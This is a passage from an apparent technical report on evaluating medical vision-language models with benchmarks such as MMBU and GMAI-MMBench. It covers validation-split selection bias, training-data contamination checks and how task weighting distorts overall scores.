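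| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.164 | 0.197 | 0.174 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | – | – | 0.338 | 0.298 |

Even the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, answers fewer than half of all the questions correctly. D'Cunha and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, so a difference like the one between GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 means very little. The list has no Gemini model.

All nine models did worse on the private hard set than on the public one, by 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points. Contamination could explain this, since the public questions are easier for developers to find. The private questions may also be harder. The two sets contain similar-looking images, but the paper points out that this doesn't make them equally difficult.

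### Closed against open questions

Models score much higher on closed questions, where they choose from a list, than on open ones. In a larger comparison of 21 models, most of them small, the average gap between closed and open scores was 24 percentage points for whole images and about the same for outlined areas. The gap was 8 points for boxed areas and 4 for detection, where many models scored so low on the closed version that their scores could not fall much further.

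Some of the gap comes from guessing. In that comparison Claude Opus 5 scored 0.128 on open questions about whole images and 0.478 on the closed versions, where the chance level is 0.199. If it knew the answer to 12.8% of the questions and guessed the rest, it would score

0.128 + 0.872 × 0.199 = 0.302.

Guessing therefore accounts for about half of the gap. Partial knowledge probably explains some of the rest, since a model that can't name a rare tumour may still rule out the other options. Scoring may also contribute, if the judge rejects correct open answers for being less specific than the label. D'Cunha and colleagues warn that the gap combines all these effects, so it does not measure how much a model depends on the image.

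The text-only check comes closer to that. When the team removed the images, five open-weight models (which anyone can download) averaged 0.182 on closed questions, against a chance level of 0.180. With the images, the same models scored between 0.299 and 0.405. The wording and options therefore reveal very little about the answers, at least to these models. The team did not run this check on the largest commercial models, which may be better at exploiting hints.

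The image helped less on open questions. OctoMed-7B, a medical model, scored 0.048 with the image and 0.045 without it. Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger general model, scored 0.117 with the image and 0.016 without it. Even with the image, both models scored too low to be of much use for naming findings without a list of options.

### Detection

In the 21-model comparison, only Claude Opus 5 did better on detection than guessing among the boxes, scoring 0.203 against 0.172 for chance. Lingshu-7B, a medical model, scored 0.012. That is so far below chance that it must often have failed to give a readable choice, which counts as wrong.

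Newer models score well above chance in the full-context comparison. On closed detection, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.612 and GPT-6 Astra 0.598. Drawing a box around the finding is still difficult, and the highest score on that task is GPT-6 Astra's 0.296. Some vision-language models can now locate findings, but even the best put the box in the wrong place about seven times in ten. A hospital that wants a model to point to fractures should test it on that specific task.

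### Why the MMBU tables disagree

The same model can score very differently in different tables. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.203 on closed detection in the 21-model comparison and 0.488 in the full-context comparison. On open questions about outlined areas, it scored 0.086 and 0.345, respectively. These gaps are larger than most of the differences between models.

The tables come from separate rounds of testing. D'Cunha and colleagues first compared 17 models, and the text-only check uses that round's protocol. They then published new results for 21 models, using a fixed program to read closed answers and the model Qwen3-32B to judge open ones. For the newest models, they used prompts that ask for structured reasoning, supplied the full description of each image, and had Claude Sonnet 5 judge the open answers. The hard-set scores come from the project's leaderboard, where models get one attempt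 and no tools. Because several things changed between rounds, it isn't possible to tell which change helped Claude Opus 5.

The change from the first round to the second was just as large for some models. On closed questions about outlined areas, Qwen2.5-VL-32B fell from 0.693, the best result in the whole table, to an ordinary 0.267, although the chance level stayed at 0.183. Scores from different rounds should therefore never appear in the same ranking.

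The choice of judge may also bias the results. In the full-context comparison, a Claude model judges the open answers of other Claude models and might favour their way of writing. This probably doesn't explain why Claude Opus 5.5 comes first, since it also leads on all four closed tasks, where scoring needs little or no judgement. But it could affect the smaller differences on open questions. An evaluator can check by having a judge from another developer mark the same replies.

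The wording of the questions also affects scores. D'Cunha and colleagues took images from GMAI-MMBench, wrote new questions with full descriptions for them, and compared models' answers with those to the original questions. Some models gained much more than others. Because the images were the same, the differences must come from the questions and the scoring. A GMAI-MMBench score therefore partly measures how well a model copes with the benchmark's question templates.

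### Medical models and their base models

MMBU includes medical models and the general models they were adapted from, which allows a direct test of whether medical training helps. The table gives closed scores from the 21-model comparison, with the medical model first in each pair.

| Medical model | Base model | Whole image | Outlined area |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | Gemma-3-4B | 0.317 / 0.296 | 0.402 / 0.323 |
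| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-4B | 0.278 / 0.296 | 0.322 / 0.323 |
| OctoMed-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.351 / 0.249 | 0.258 / 0.289 |
| OctoMed-2-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.342 / 0.321 | 0.263 / 0.291 |
| Lingshu-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.150 / 0.249 | 0.170 / 0.289 |
| Lingshu-32B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.333 / 0.320 | 0.311 / 0.267 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 0.157 / 0.254 | 0.250 / 0.331 |

Only MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-32B beat their base models on both tasks. LLaVA-Med and Lingshu-7B did worse than their base models on both, and scored below chance (0.199) on whole images. As with detection, this suggests that they often failed to give a usable answer. LLaVA-Med had the same problem in 2024, when it scored 19.60% on GMAI-MMBench against 37.96% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B. Chen and colleagues attributed the medical models' low scores to difficulty in following instructions.

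Medical training may therefore teach a model some medicine while making it worse at answering in the required form, and the two effects are hard to separate in a single score. MedGemma-4B, for example, beats its base model here but fell well below it on Med-CMR. Anyone evaluating a medical model should count its unreadable replies before drawing conclusions about its medical knowledge.

Medically adapted models look better on older benchmarks. In the first round of testing, every adapted model beat its base model on PathVQA, VQA-RAD and SLAKE combined, but on the corresponding parts of MMBU only OctoMed clearly did. MedGemma scored about the same as its base model, and the Lingshu models scored worse than theirs. D'Cunha and colleagues think this is because developers often train medical models on the training splits of the older benchmarks. They found no overlap between MMBU's datasets and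 the training data that the adapted models' developers had published. That makes MMBU the fairer test, though published lists of training data can be incomplete.

Question-by-question results also show that the extra training changed little. In that first round, even the three medical models with the largest gains had the same result as their base models, both right or both wrong, on 68% to 75% of closed classification questions. MedGemma-4B had the highest share of wins, correctly answering 18.7% of questions that its base model got wrong. The reverse happened on 13.4%, so the net gain was about five questions in a hundred. Before paying extra for a medical version, a buyer should ask how its base model did on the same questions, compared one by one.

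### Choosing questions for the collapsed-lung flag

GMAI-MMBench has some suitable questions for the hospital that wants to flag collapsed lungs, but too few. The early version's list includes 58 chest X-rays, for questions about the whole image, from a collection made for detecting collapsed lungs. The benchmark allows at most 30 cases per answer, so no more than 30 of these X-rays can show a collapsed lung. With 30 cases, the hospital could measure a sensitivity near 90% only to within about 11 percentage points, and its specification requires about 140 such cases.

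Those X-rays can still help narrow the choice of model. The hospital could put its own yes/no question about them to ten models and drop any that miss half the collapsed lungs or often fail to answer yes or no. It would then test the two or three best on its own 7,000 X-rays.

A hospital that wants a model to draft reports needs different test questions. Nobody gives a reporting model a list of possible findings, so the open questions in MMBU are closer to the real task than any multiple-choice questions. The hospital would also need questions that cover whole scans, questions that test left and right, and questions about images with no abnormality, which would show whether the model invents findings.

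## Scoring on the validation split when test answers are withheld

Anyone can score a model on GMAI-MMBench's 4,550 validation questions, because the answers are public. Only the benchmark's makers can score the 21,281 test questions, so many developers publish only a validation score. That score is a fair estimate of how well the model answers such questions, provided that nobody used the validation questions to make choices about the model and the answers were not in its training data. Outsiders can rarely confirm either condition.

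### How to obtain a test score

Chen and colleagues set up the benchmark to run in VLMEvalKit, a free program that puts questions to a model and scores the replies. The validation file includes the answers, but the test file omits them to prevent leaks. On the test split, the program collects the model's replies, then stops with an error because it has no answers to compare them with. The replies remain in a spreadsheet on the user's computer. The user emails it to the benchmark's makers with the names of the model and the team and a link to a preprint. The makers calculate the accuracy and update their leaderboard from time to time.

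Few outsiders seem to have done this. The leaderboard on the dataset's page lists 29 models, the same 29 that Chen and colleagues tested for the main tables of their paper. The preprint requirement is also an obstacle for a hospital that only wants to compare three products before buying one.

Other software steers users towards the validation split. EvalScope's *VLMEvalKit Backend*, a guide to running VLMEvalKit from another evaluation program, lists only the validation version of GMAI-MMBench, although it lists both validation and test versions of several other benchmarks. In *Baichuan-Omni-1.5 Technical Report*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) give only a validation score, 49.9%, for their model, which handles text, images, video and sound. They call it the highest score in their comparison, but their table lists 50.7% for Qwen2-VL-72B. In *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for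 Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2025) report beating earlier models on 17 of the 18 tasks, but don't name the split when describing this result.

Two reports do give test scores. *GMAI-VL & GMAI-VL-5.5M* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2024) reports 61.74% on validation and 62.43% on test for the medical model GMAI-VL. *Sage-Med* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.07% and 71.26% for a newer one. Both models come from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, which also led the work on the benchmark, and 12 of GMAI-VL's 18 authors also co-wrote GMAI-MMBench. The people building these models therefore had easier access to test scores than their competitors, though this is not evidence of cheating.

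The test answers are also less secret than the procedure suggests. The test images are public, and so are most of the source datasets and their labels, so anyone who traced an image to its source could look up the answer. Few people would go to that trouble, but a developer who trains a model on those datasets may unintentionally expose it to the same labels.

### Choosing the best version

Suppose a developer saves ten checkpoints (copies of a model from different points in its training), scores them all on the validation split, and publishes the highest score. Validation splits are meant for choosing between checkpoints, but it is a mistake to present the winning score as if it came from questions that had played no part in the choice.

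The size of the error depends on how much scores vary by luck. A model with true accuracy p, tested on n independent questions, has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For p = 0.5 and n = 4,550, the standard error is 0.74 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±1.5 points. Suppose all ten checkpoints are equally good and their errors are independent. The highest of their ten scores will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so publishing that score overstates the result by an average of 1.54 × 0.74, or about 1.1 points.

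| Equally good versions tried | False gain on all 4,550 questions | False gain on a task with 70 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 9.2 points |
| 100 | 1.9 points | 15.0 points |

The same arithmetic applies to prompts, image sizes and rules for reading the model's replies. It overestimates the false gain for checkpoints from a single training run, because they get many of the same questions right and wrong. If the correlation between their errors is r, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). At r = 0.75, ten checkpoints give a false gain of about 0.6 points instead of 1.1.

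A false gain of one point matters when two models score as closely as Baichuan-Omni-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-72B, which differ by 0.8 points, but hardly matters when they are 20 points apart. Both models answered the same questions, so the margin of error for the difference depends on how often exactly one of them was right. If that happened on 30% of the questions, the margin is about ±1.6 points, and the 0.8-point difference is too small to show which model is better.

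Scores for single tasks are much less certain. The published test scores for recognising the stage of an operation are all multiples of 1/350, so that task has 350 test questions and, if the validation split is proportional, about 70 to 75 validation questions. With 70 questions the 95% margin is about ±12 points, so a model that scores 45% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 33% to 57%. Nervous tissue has only 198 test questions and probably about 40 validation questions, which gives a margin of about ±15 points. Choosing a model for the operating theatre from such a score is little better than choosing at random, unless the candidates are very far apart.

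All these margins are too narrow, because they treat the questions as independent. Questions from one dataset usually share a scanner or camera, a labelling scheme and often the same wrong options. A model that misunderstands one label may get every question with that label wrong. A common correction multiplies the variance by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of questions per dataset and ρ is the correlation between results within a dataset. If all 284 datasets contributed equally to the validation split, m would be 16. With ρ = 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, the variance is 2.5 times as large and the margin grows from ±1.5 to ±2.3 points. An evaluator who knows the source of each question can avoid guessing ρ. The method is to draw whole datasets at random, with replacement, recalculate the score, repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle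 95% of the results.

### Published answers in training data

Once answers are on the web, developers can train on them without knowing it. The answers may come with a question that has been copied directly, translated or reworded by another model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two general language models, describes a search for such material in the data from the later stages of training. The developers compared every training sample with the questions from 30 benchmarks, using similarity measures to find possible matches and a language model to confirm them. They removed 20,671 samples, which made up about 0.09% of the data and matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions.

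A developer's assurance that overlap was a tiny share of the training data is therefore worth very little. Memorising the answers to 6% of the questions would raise a model's score from 50% to 53%, and that 3-point gain is twice the sampling margin on the full validation split. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* adds that developers use benchmarks to choose checkpoints, so contamination can lead them to keep a worse model.

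Evaluators usually can't search a developer's training data, so they have to look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tested four methods for doing this on small open models and found two of them unreliable.

One useful method relies on the order of the questions. If a model has never seen a dataset, the order of the questions should not affect the probability that the model assigns to the answers. Xu and colleagues compared the published order with 10,000 random shuffles and calculated

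p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order) / 10,001.

A small p suggests that the model was trained on the questions in their published order. On a public copy of part of OmniMedVQA, all five models tested had a p below 0.003, while BLIP-2, an older general model with no known training on medical questions, had a p of 1.000. This is good evidence that the questions were in the five models' training data, though MedGemma's result isn't significant under the strictest correction for multiple tests. It doesn't show how much the training raised their scores.

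On PathVQA, LLaVA-OneVision and the comparison model, BLIP-2, both gave low p-values (0.002 and 0.0016). Xu and colleagues attribute both results to the dataset itself, in which questions about the same source image are probably grouped together. Without BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision's result would have looked like contamination. On SLAKE, only Qwen2.5-VL gave a suspicious result that held up, and on VQA-RAD no model did.

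The BLIP-2 results also showed that two methods were unreliable. One involves identifying questions that are much easier for one model than for others, and the second involves identifying pairs of models with the same easiest questions. On SLAKE, the 25 easiest questions were identical for CheXagent and LLaVA-OneVision. Xu and colleagues at first took this as a sign of shared training data, but withdrew that interpretation when BLIP-2 showed the same pattern.

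The remaining method compares images. Xu and colleagues searched 1.85 million figures from medical papers for close matches to the test images, and found one for 19.8% of SLAKE's images, or 4.2% with a stricter image encoder. They then looked at all 20 images that either encoder had flagged, and at most one was a true copy. The others matched the same kind of picture, such as a frontal chest X-ray, from a different patient. The models also did no better on SLAKE questions about flagged images than on the rest.

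An evaluator could run the order test on GMAI-MMBench's validation questions, with a model from before August 2024 as the control. The test requires the probabilities behind each answer, which are available for open-weight models but rarely for commercial ones. A negative result would be weak evidence that a model had not trained on the questions, because a developer who shuffles them before training removes the trace.

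### Training on labelled images

Chen and colleagues expected labelled images to stay out of training data, but MedDr's developers had already turned such images into training questions. Chen and colleagues even praise this approach and recommend it to developers of future medical models.

Li and colleagues took that approach much further with GMAI-VL. They collected 219 labelled datasets and recorded each image's type, label and hospital department, plus a box around any labelled area. They gave this information to GPT-4o, which wrote descriptions, questions and answers. A retinal photograph labelled "moderate nonproliferative diabetic retinopathy", for example, became a question about whether the image shows hard exudates (yellowish deposits in the retina). This produced 5.5 million training samples.

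Adding these samples to the team's other training data raised the GMAI-MMBench test score from 56.23% to 62.43%, but the effect varied widely by task. Accuracy at recognising a surgeon's actions rose from 35.77% to 72.31%, while accuracy at recognising organs in the chest fell from 69.29% to 58.12%. The surgical score probably rose because the new training data included surgical images from the benchmark's own sources. Scores on this benchmark can't show whether the model learned to recognise surgical actions in general or only as they are filmed and labelled in one dataset.

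To guard against leaks, Li and colleagues trained only on the public training portions of datasets, and they say that the benchmark's images come only from public test portions. They also checked that no training image shared an MD5 hash (a short code calculated from a file's contents) with a benchmark image.

Matching hashes prove that two files are identical, but saving a JPEG as a PNG changes the hash without changing how the picture looks. Chen and colleagues flattened scans into colour pictures and stored them all as PNG files, so an MD5 check against the original files could miss every copy. The check would work only if the team had put its training images through exactly the same conversion.

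A perceptual hash is better suited to this. *WasteBench* (2026), a benchmark for finding waste in photographs, calculates one from a small grey copy of each image, so resized and re-encoded copies usually get the same code. Duplicates are harder to identify in medical images because scans of different patients can look so alike. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026), an audit of models that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, uses a similar hash but treats close matches only as possible duplicates. No radiologist had checked them, so the audit repeated its analysis without any of the matched images.

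Neither kind of hash accounts for the patterns a model learns from a dataset. The only sure protection is to leave out every test question whose source dataset was also used for training. *From Compound Figures to Medical Multi-image Reasoning* (2025) reports removing 2,058 questions from OmniMedVQA for this reason, which left 86,938. This requires a complete list of the training sources, which developers who start from someone else's general model seldom have for that model.

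### Validation and test scores compared

In 2024, the validation split gave nearly the same results as the test split, which is the best argument for using it. Across the 29 models on the leaderboard, the two scores differed by 0.8 points on average and never by more than 1.9. Sampling error alone would produce an average difference of about 0.6 points. Twenty of the models did slightly better on the test split.

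| Model | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.53% | 53.96% |
| MiniCPM-V2 | 41.79% | 42.54% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 41.73% | 43.43% |
| GMAI-VL, first training stage only | 51.49% | 53.69% |
| GMAI-VL, complete | 61.74% | 62.43% |
| Sage-Med-Preview | 70.07% | 71.26% |

This is close enough to sort models into strong, middling and weak, but not to rank models with similar scores. MiniCPM-V2 is ahead of DeepSeek-VL-7B by 0.06 points on validation but behind it by 0.89 on test. The makers' leaderboard ranks models by validation score, so it still places MiniCPM-V2 higher.

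The 2024 models came out before the answers did, so their developers could not have tuned or trained on the published questions. Their scores show that the two splits are about equally difficult, but can't show whether such tuning or training has inflated a validation score from 2026.

The newer results suggest that neither GMAI-VL nor Sage-Med-Preview had memorised many published answers. Memorisation should have raised their validation scores clearly above their test scores, but both did slightly worse on validation. Selection may have slightly inflated GMAI-VL's validation score. From the first training stage to the complete model, its score rose by 10.25 points on validation and 8.74 on test, as one would expect if the team had been guided by validation scores, but the difference could easily be chance. Li and colleagues also report test scores for five versions of the model, so they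 did not reserve the test split for one final measurement. This matters little here, because picking the best of five equally good versions on such a large split would add only about 0.4 points, and the complete model beat the next best version by 1.73.

Comparing validation and test scores can't detect contamination that affects both splits. The makers drew both from the same collection of datasets, so a model trained on those datasets scores higher on both. For the same reason, neither score measures how well a model will do at a hospital whose scanners, patients and labelling habits are new to it.

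*Sage-Med* has some evidence on that question, from private tests supplied by 14 hospitals and institutions. On five broad public benchmarks, including GMAI-MMBench, the medical model Hulu-Med-235B averaged 78.37% and the general model GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 76.81%. On the private tests that all the compared models completed, GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 51.24% and Hulu-Med no more than 42.97%. The reversal is partly due to the private tasks, which include drawing boxes around findings, something Hulu-Med does badly. Still, a buyer relying on the public average would have picked the model that did worse on the private tests.

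Sage-Med-Preview came first on the private tests, with 57.72%. Its developers had kept the test images separate from the training data by institution and by case, and left out the one test where they couldn't do this. Yang and colleagues also tested their model on 11,530 cases of their own, where it beat earlier medical models by 16.7%, compared with 20.7% on public data. In both reports, the developers chose the private cases, which outsiders can't inspect.

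### Getting a more trustworthy score

A developer with only the validation split can still avoid the selection effect by dividing the 4,550 questions in two, keeping all questions from one dataset together. The developer then chooses the model and prompt on one half and publishes the score from the other. The margin of error widens to about ±2 points, or more after allowing for questions that share a dataset. Splitting the questions doesn't address contamination, so a test score obtained by email is still worth having. The test score's margin is only about ±0.7 points, before allowing for shared datasets.

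Private questions, like those in part of MMBU's difficult set, are the usual protection against contamination. But sending them to a commercial model gives its developer a copy, so the evaluator needs terms that forbid the developer from training on them.

For a hospital, the best questions come from its own recent images. X-rays taken after a model's release can't have been in its training data, and they come from the hospital's own scanners and patients. The hospital that wants to flag collapsed lungs could gather a practice set of 60 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 60 without, and use it to compare models and prompts. It would then choose one model and prompt and run them once on the 7,000 X-rays of the real test.

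The report of that test should list every run, including the abandoned ones, because readers can't judge a winning score without knowing how many versions competed. With invented numbers, it might read:

- **Tried:** three models with four prompts each, making 12 combinations, all on the practice set.
- **Chosen:** the combination that found 55 of the 60 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 92%.
- **Final test, run once:** 120 of 140 collapsed lungs found, a sensitivity of 86%, with a 95% confidence interval from 79% to 91%.

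The model has failed, because the hospital had required the whole interval to lie above 80%. Picking the luckiest of 12 combinations could easily explain the drop from 92% to 86%. Adjusting the prompt and running the 7,000 X-rays again would turn them into a validation split, so the hospital would need new ones for the final test. At 200 X-rays a day, collecting them would take five weeks.

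## Correcting for a task mix dominated by diagnosis

A model's overall score depends on how many questions each task supplies as well as on how well the model does each task. About half of the questions in GMAI-MMBench ask for a diagnosis, so a model can get a respectable overall score even if it does no better than chance at grading the severity of disease, as GPT-4o did in 2024.

### Why half the questions are about diagnosis

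In the supplement to the first version of their paper, Chen and colleagues list 25,898 questions with one right answer, of which 11,727 (45%) ask for a diagnosis. The text beside the supplement's chart gives the share as 18.6%, which doesn't follow from any of the counts in the table. In a September 2024 revision, they changed the text to 51.6% and the counts to 10,167 out of 20,244 (50%). The new percentage seems to be a share of the answer labels, but unlike the old one, it is close to the share of questions.

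The two tables differ mainly in how they count images with an outlined area. The benchmark has two questions for each of these images, one with a mask and one with a contour. The first version counts both questions, as does the official total of 25,831, while the revised table counts each image once.

A third estimate uses the published scores, which show how many test questions each of the smaller tasks has, such as the 350 on the stage of an operation. Given those counts, the overall scores imply about 9,700 diagnosis questions, or 47% of the test questions in the 18 tasks.

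The imbalance comes from the limit of 30 cases per answer label. In the revised table, diagnosis has 364 labels and severity grading has 64 (356 and 65 in the first version). Both tasks have nearly 30 cases per label, so diagnosis ends up with about six times as many cases. Medicine has far more names for diseases than grades of severity, so any benchmark that gives each label the same number of cases will consist largely of diagnosis.

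### The two averages

A question-weighted average counts every question equally, and a task-weighted average counts every task equally:

question-weighted = (n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … + n₁₈s₁₈) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₁₈)

task-weighted = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₈) / 18,

where s is the score on a task and n its number of questions. The table gives GPT-4o's test scores from 2024, with question counts worked out from the scores.

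| Task | Test questions | Chance | GPT-4o | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease diagnosis | about 9,700 | 26.7% | 61.5% | 34.8 |
| Severity grading | 1,332 | 32.4% | 33.9% | 1.5 |
| Surgical instruments | 1,169 | 21.4% | 29.5% | 8.1 |
| Abdominal organs | 950 | 21.4% | 53.8% | 32.4 |
| Attribute recognition | 869 | 38.2% | 38.3% | 0.1 |
| Chest organs | 850 | 21.2% | 65.9% | 44.7 |
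| Head and neck organs | 750 | 22.9% | 69.5% | 46.5 |
| Microorganisms | 674 | 27.0% | 56.4% | 29.4 |
| Counting | 665 | 24.1% | 46.6% | 22.6 |
| Bone | 650 | 22.9% | 57.1% | 34.2 |
| Blood vessels | 572 | 22.7% | 61.0% | 38.3 |
| Cells | 559 | 22.7% | 49.0% | 26.3 |
| Surgeon's actions | 520 | 24.2% | 22.9% | −1.3 |
| Stage of an operation | 350 | 23.7% | 39.4% | 15.7 |
| Pelvic organs | 300 | 22.3% | 48.7% | 26.3 |
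| Muscle | 250 | 20.0% | 34.0% | 14.0 |
| Image quality | 247 | 27.1% | 46.6% | 19.4 |
| Nervous tissue | 198 | 24.8% | 75.3% | 50.5 |

GPT-4o's published total is 53.96%, but the average of its 18 task scores, weighted equally, is 49.4%. Chen and colleagues call their metric "macro-averaged accuracy", which usually means averaging within groups and then across them. If the groups were the tasks, the total would have been 49.4%. But the formula in their supplement divides right answers by questions, and weighting the task scores by the revised question counts gives 53.6%, close to the published total. They may have meant an average over answer labels, which would give nearly the same result as the formula because most labels have about 30 cases.

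GPT-4o's scores on severity grading, attribute recognition and surgeon's actions are indistinguishable from guessing. The 95% margin for severity grading alone is about ±2.5 points, and the published chance levels seem to come from a single round of random guessing, which adds more noise. The other models did little better. Yi-VL-6B scored highest of the 50 models on severity grading, with 36.7%, but its overall score was only 34.3%.

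The choice of average also changes the ranking. These are the eight models with the highest published totals:

| Model | Published total | Task-weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.96% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 48.36% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 44.93% | 38.4% |
| GPT-4V | 44.08% | 38.6% |
| MedDr | 43.69% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 43.43% | 37.4% |
| MiniCPM-V2 | 42.54% | 35.4% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 42.16% | 36.4% |

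Below the top two, each neighbouring pair swaps places. The gaps are small, and the task-weighted average has a wider margin of error (about ±1.0 points, against ±0.7) because it gives the small tasks more weight. The order of GPT-4V and Gemini 1.0 therefore depended on the task mix, but the table doesn't prove that GPT-4V was better.

A 10-point gain in diagnosis alone raises the published total by 4.7 points. The same gain in severity grading raises it by 0.6 points, and in surgeon's actions by 0.3. If a new version of a model gained 3 points on diagnosis and lost 20 on severity grading, its total would still rise slightly. A developer choosing between versions by their totals would therefore keep the new one, even though it is much worse at severity grading.

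Weighting all tasks equally doesn't solve this, because eight of the 18 tasks concern anatomy, such as naming organs or blood vessels, and together they make up 44% of the average. The share for severity grading falls from 6.5% to 5.6%. The 18 categories exist to sort labels, not to reflect how much each task matters to a patient.

### Scores by department

Chen and colleagues give these test scores for GPT-4o by hospital department:

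| Department | Chance | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Neurosurgery | 24.0% | 91.6% |
| Infectious diseases | 31.1% | 74.2% |
| Ear, nose and throat; head and neck surgery | 22.5% | 67.0% |
| Cardiovascular surgery | 22.8% | 66.8% |
| Sports medicine | 22.9% | 64.6% |
| Nephrology and hypertension | 22.9% | 64.6% |
| Endocrinology | 21.0% | 64.5% |
| Orthopaedic surgery | 25.9% | 62.8% |
| Pulmonary medicine | 24.7% | 58.4% |
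| Medical oncology | 27.8% | 57.9% |
| Gastroenterology and hepatology | 26.0% | 55.9% |
| Ophthalmology | 30.4% | 55.2% |
| Dermatology | 25.2% | 48.5% |
| Haematology | 24.5% | 48.5% |
| Urology | 29.2% | 46.2% |
| Laboratory medicine and pathology | 29.0% | 43.5% |
| Obstetrics and gynaecology | 29.2% | 37.6% |
| General surgery | 22.2% | 35.1% |

GPT-4o's neurosurgery score does not show that it was ready for neurosurgery, because the questions must have been easy. They have only nine different answers, and MMAlaya, a weak model that scored 32.3% overall, answered 83.6% of the questions correctly. General surgery probably comes last because most of its questions are about instruments, surgeons' actions and stages of operations, on which nearly every model did poorly. A department's score therefore reflects its tasks as much as its specialty.

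### What a diagnosis leaves undecided

A diagnosis is rarely enough to decide on treatment. "Diabetic retinopathy" can be the correct diagnosis both for a patient who needs another photograph in a year and for one who may go blind without prompt treatment. The table lists other judgements that affect what happens to a patient.

| Judgement | What may depend on it | Coverage in GMAI-MMBench |
|---|---|---|
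| Severity | Whether to treat now or wait | 6.5% of test questions |
| Image quality | Whether to take the picture again | 1.2% of test questions |
| Location | Where to operate or take a biopsy | Questions ask what a marked structure is, not where a finding lies |
| Side | Which lung to drain or which kidney to remove | None; left and right share a label |
| Change since an earlier scan | Whether a treatment is working | None; each question has one image |
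| Next step | Whether to scan again, refer or discharge | None |
| "Normal" | Whether the patient can go home | Some answers, such as "healthy bone" |
| "Cannot tell" | Whether to order another test | None; the makers removed images with unclear targets |

The test counts refusals such as "cannot tell" as errors, so a model always scores best by guessing, which is dangerous in clinical use.

### Is diagnosis a good stand-in for the rest?

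There are good reasons to give diagnosis a large share of the questions. Diagnosis usually comes before other clinical tasks, and grading the severity of the wrong disease is useless. A benchmark with few diagnosis questions would also have to leave out many diseases, including rare ones that clinicians themselves may miss. And if models that diagnose well also do the other tasks well, the mix hardly affects which model ranks first.

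The 2024 scores allow a test of that last argument. Among the 25 models that beat chance on diagnosis in the main results, diagnosis scores had a correlation of 0.87 with scores for recognising chest organs and −0.05 with scores for grading severity, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Diagnosis scores were therefore a good guide to organ recognition but not to severity grading. The second figure is weaker evidence, because hardly any model could grade severity and there was little real skill to predict. The correlation may be higher among current models, but an evaluator should check this rather than assume it.

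*GMAI-VL & GMAI-VL-5.5M* gives more evidence from a later model. GMAI-VL scored 67.1% on diagnosis, less than 6 points above GPT-4o, and 75.3% on attribute recognition, 37 points above GPT-4o. Diagnosis accounted for only about a third of its overall lead. Training on similar labelled images probably explains much of the rest, so GMAI-VL may not do as well on attributes in other tests. Still, two models with similar diagnosis scores can differ widely on another task.

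The argument about coverage is sounder, but it only justifies having many diagnosis questions, not letting them determine the total score. An evaluator can keep all 364 diagnosis labels and report diagnosis as one score among several.

### How other benchmarks divide their questions

Med-CMR reports its multiple-choice results for seven skills. Gong and colleagues give these scores for GPT-5:

| Skill | GPT-5 |
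|---|---|
| Telling similar findings apart | 71.45% |
| Combining several abnormalities | 69.00% |
| Finding small objects | 66.08% |
| Spatial understanding | 62.06% |
| Causal reasoning | 60.30% |
| Predicting change over time | 58.33% |
| Rare cases | 55.19% |

GPT-5's seven scores average 63.2%, but its published total is 57.81% because rare cases pull it down. The scores of another model, Lingshu-7B, imply that rare cases make up more than half of the multiple-choice questions, if the total counts every question equally. The largest category therefore lowers GPT-5's total here, whereas the largest category on GMAI-MMBench raised GPT-4o's, so totals from the two benchmarks are not comparable, even for the same model.

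The name of a skill can also mislead. Gong and colleagues illustrate "predicting change over time" with images of stained colon tissue on days 0, 7, 14 and 21 and a question about which immune cells build up, although the name suggests comparing a patient's scans. Their example of causal reasoning comes from an experiment on ventilated animals, and their example of a rare case is a laboratory gel. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of the questions before treating a skill score as evidence about patient care.

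*OmniBrainBench* (2026), a brain imaging benchmark, follows the course of a patient's care more closely than GMAI-MMBench. Its tasks cover anatomy and diagnosis, but also screening for abnormalities, assessment before surgery, choice of treatment and factors that affect prognosis. It therefore has more relevant questions for a hospital interested in what comes after diagnosis, though only about the brain.

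MMBU's four tasks differ in answer format, so readers can't tell from the total score how well a model grades severity. D'Cunha and colleagues break the results down by 35 kinds of imaging, but they say readers need the number of questions in each to tell whether the differences are related to sample size.

### Reporting, weighting and minimum scores

An evaluator should start by reporting every task separately, with its number of questions, its chance level and a margin of error. It helps to add the share of the room above chance that the model gained:

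(score − chance) / (100 − chance).

For GPT-4o this is 47% on diagnosis and 2% on severity grading.

If a single number is necessary, its weights should come from the intended use, and the evaluator should fix them before seeing any scores. Suppose an eye clinic gives severity grading a weight of 50%, diagnosis 30% and image quality 20%. Using the 2024 scores (which cover all kinds of image, so this only illustrates the method), GPT-4V gets

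0.5 × 27.55 + 0.3 × 52.88 + 0.2 × 32.79 = 36.2,

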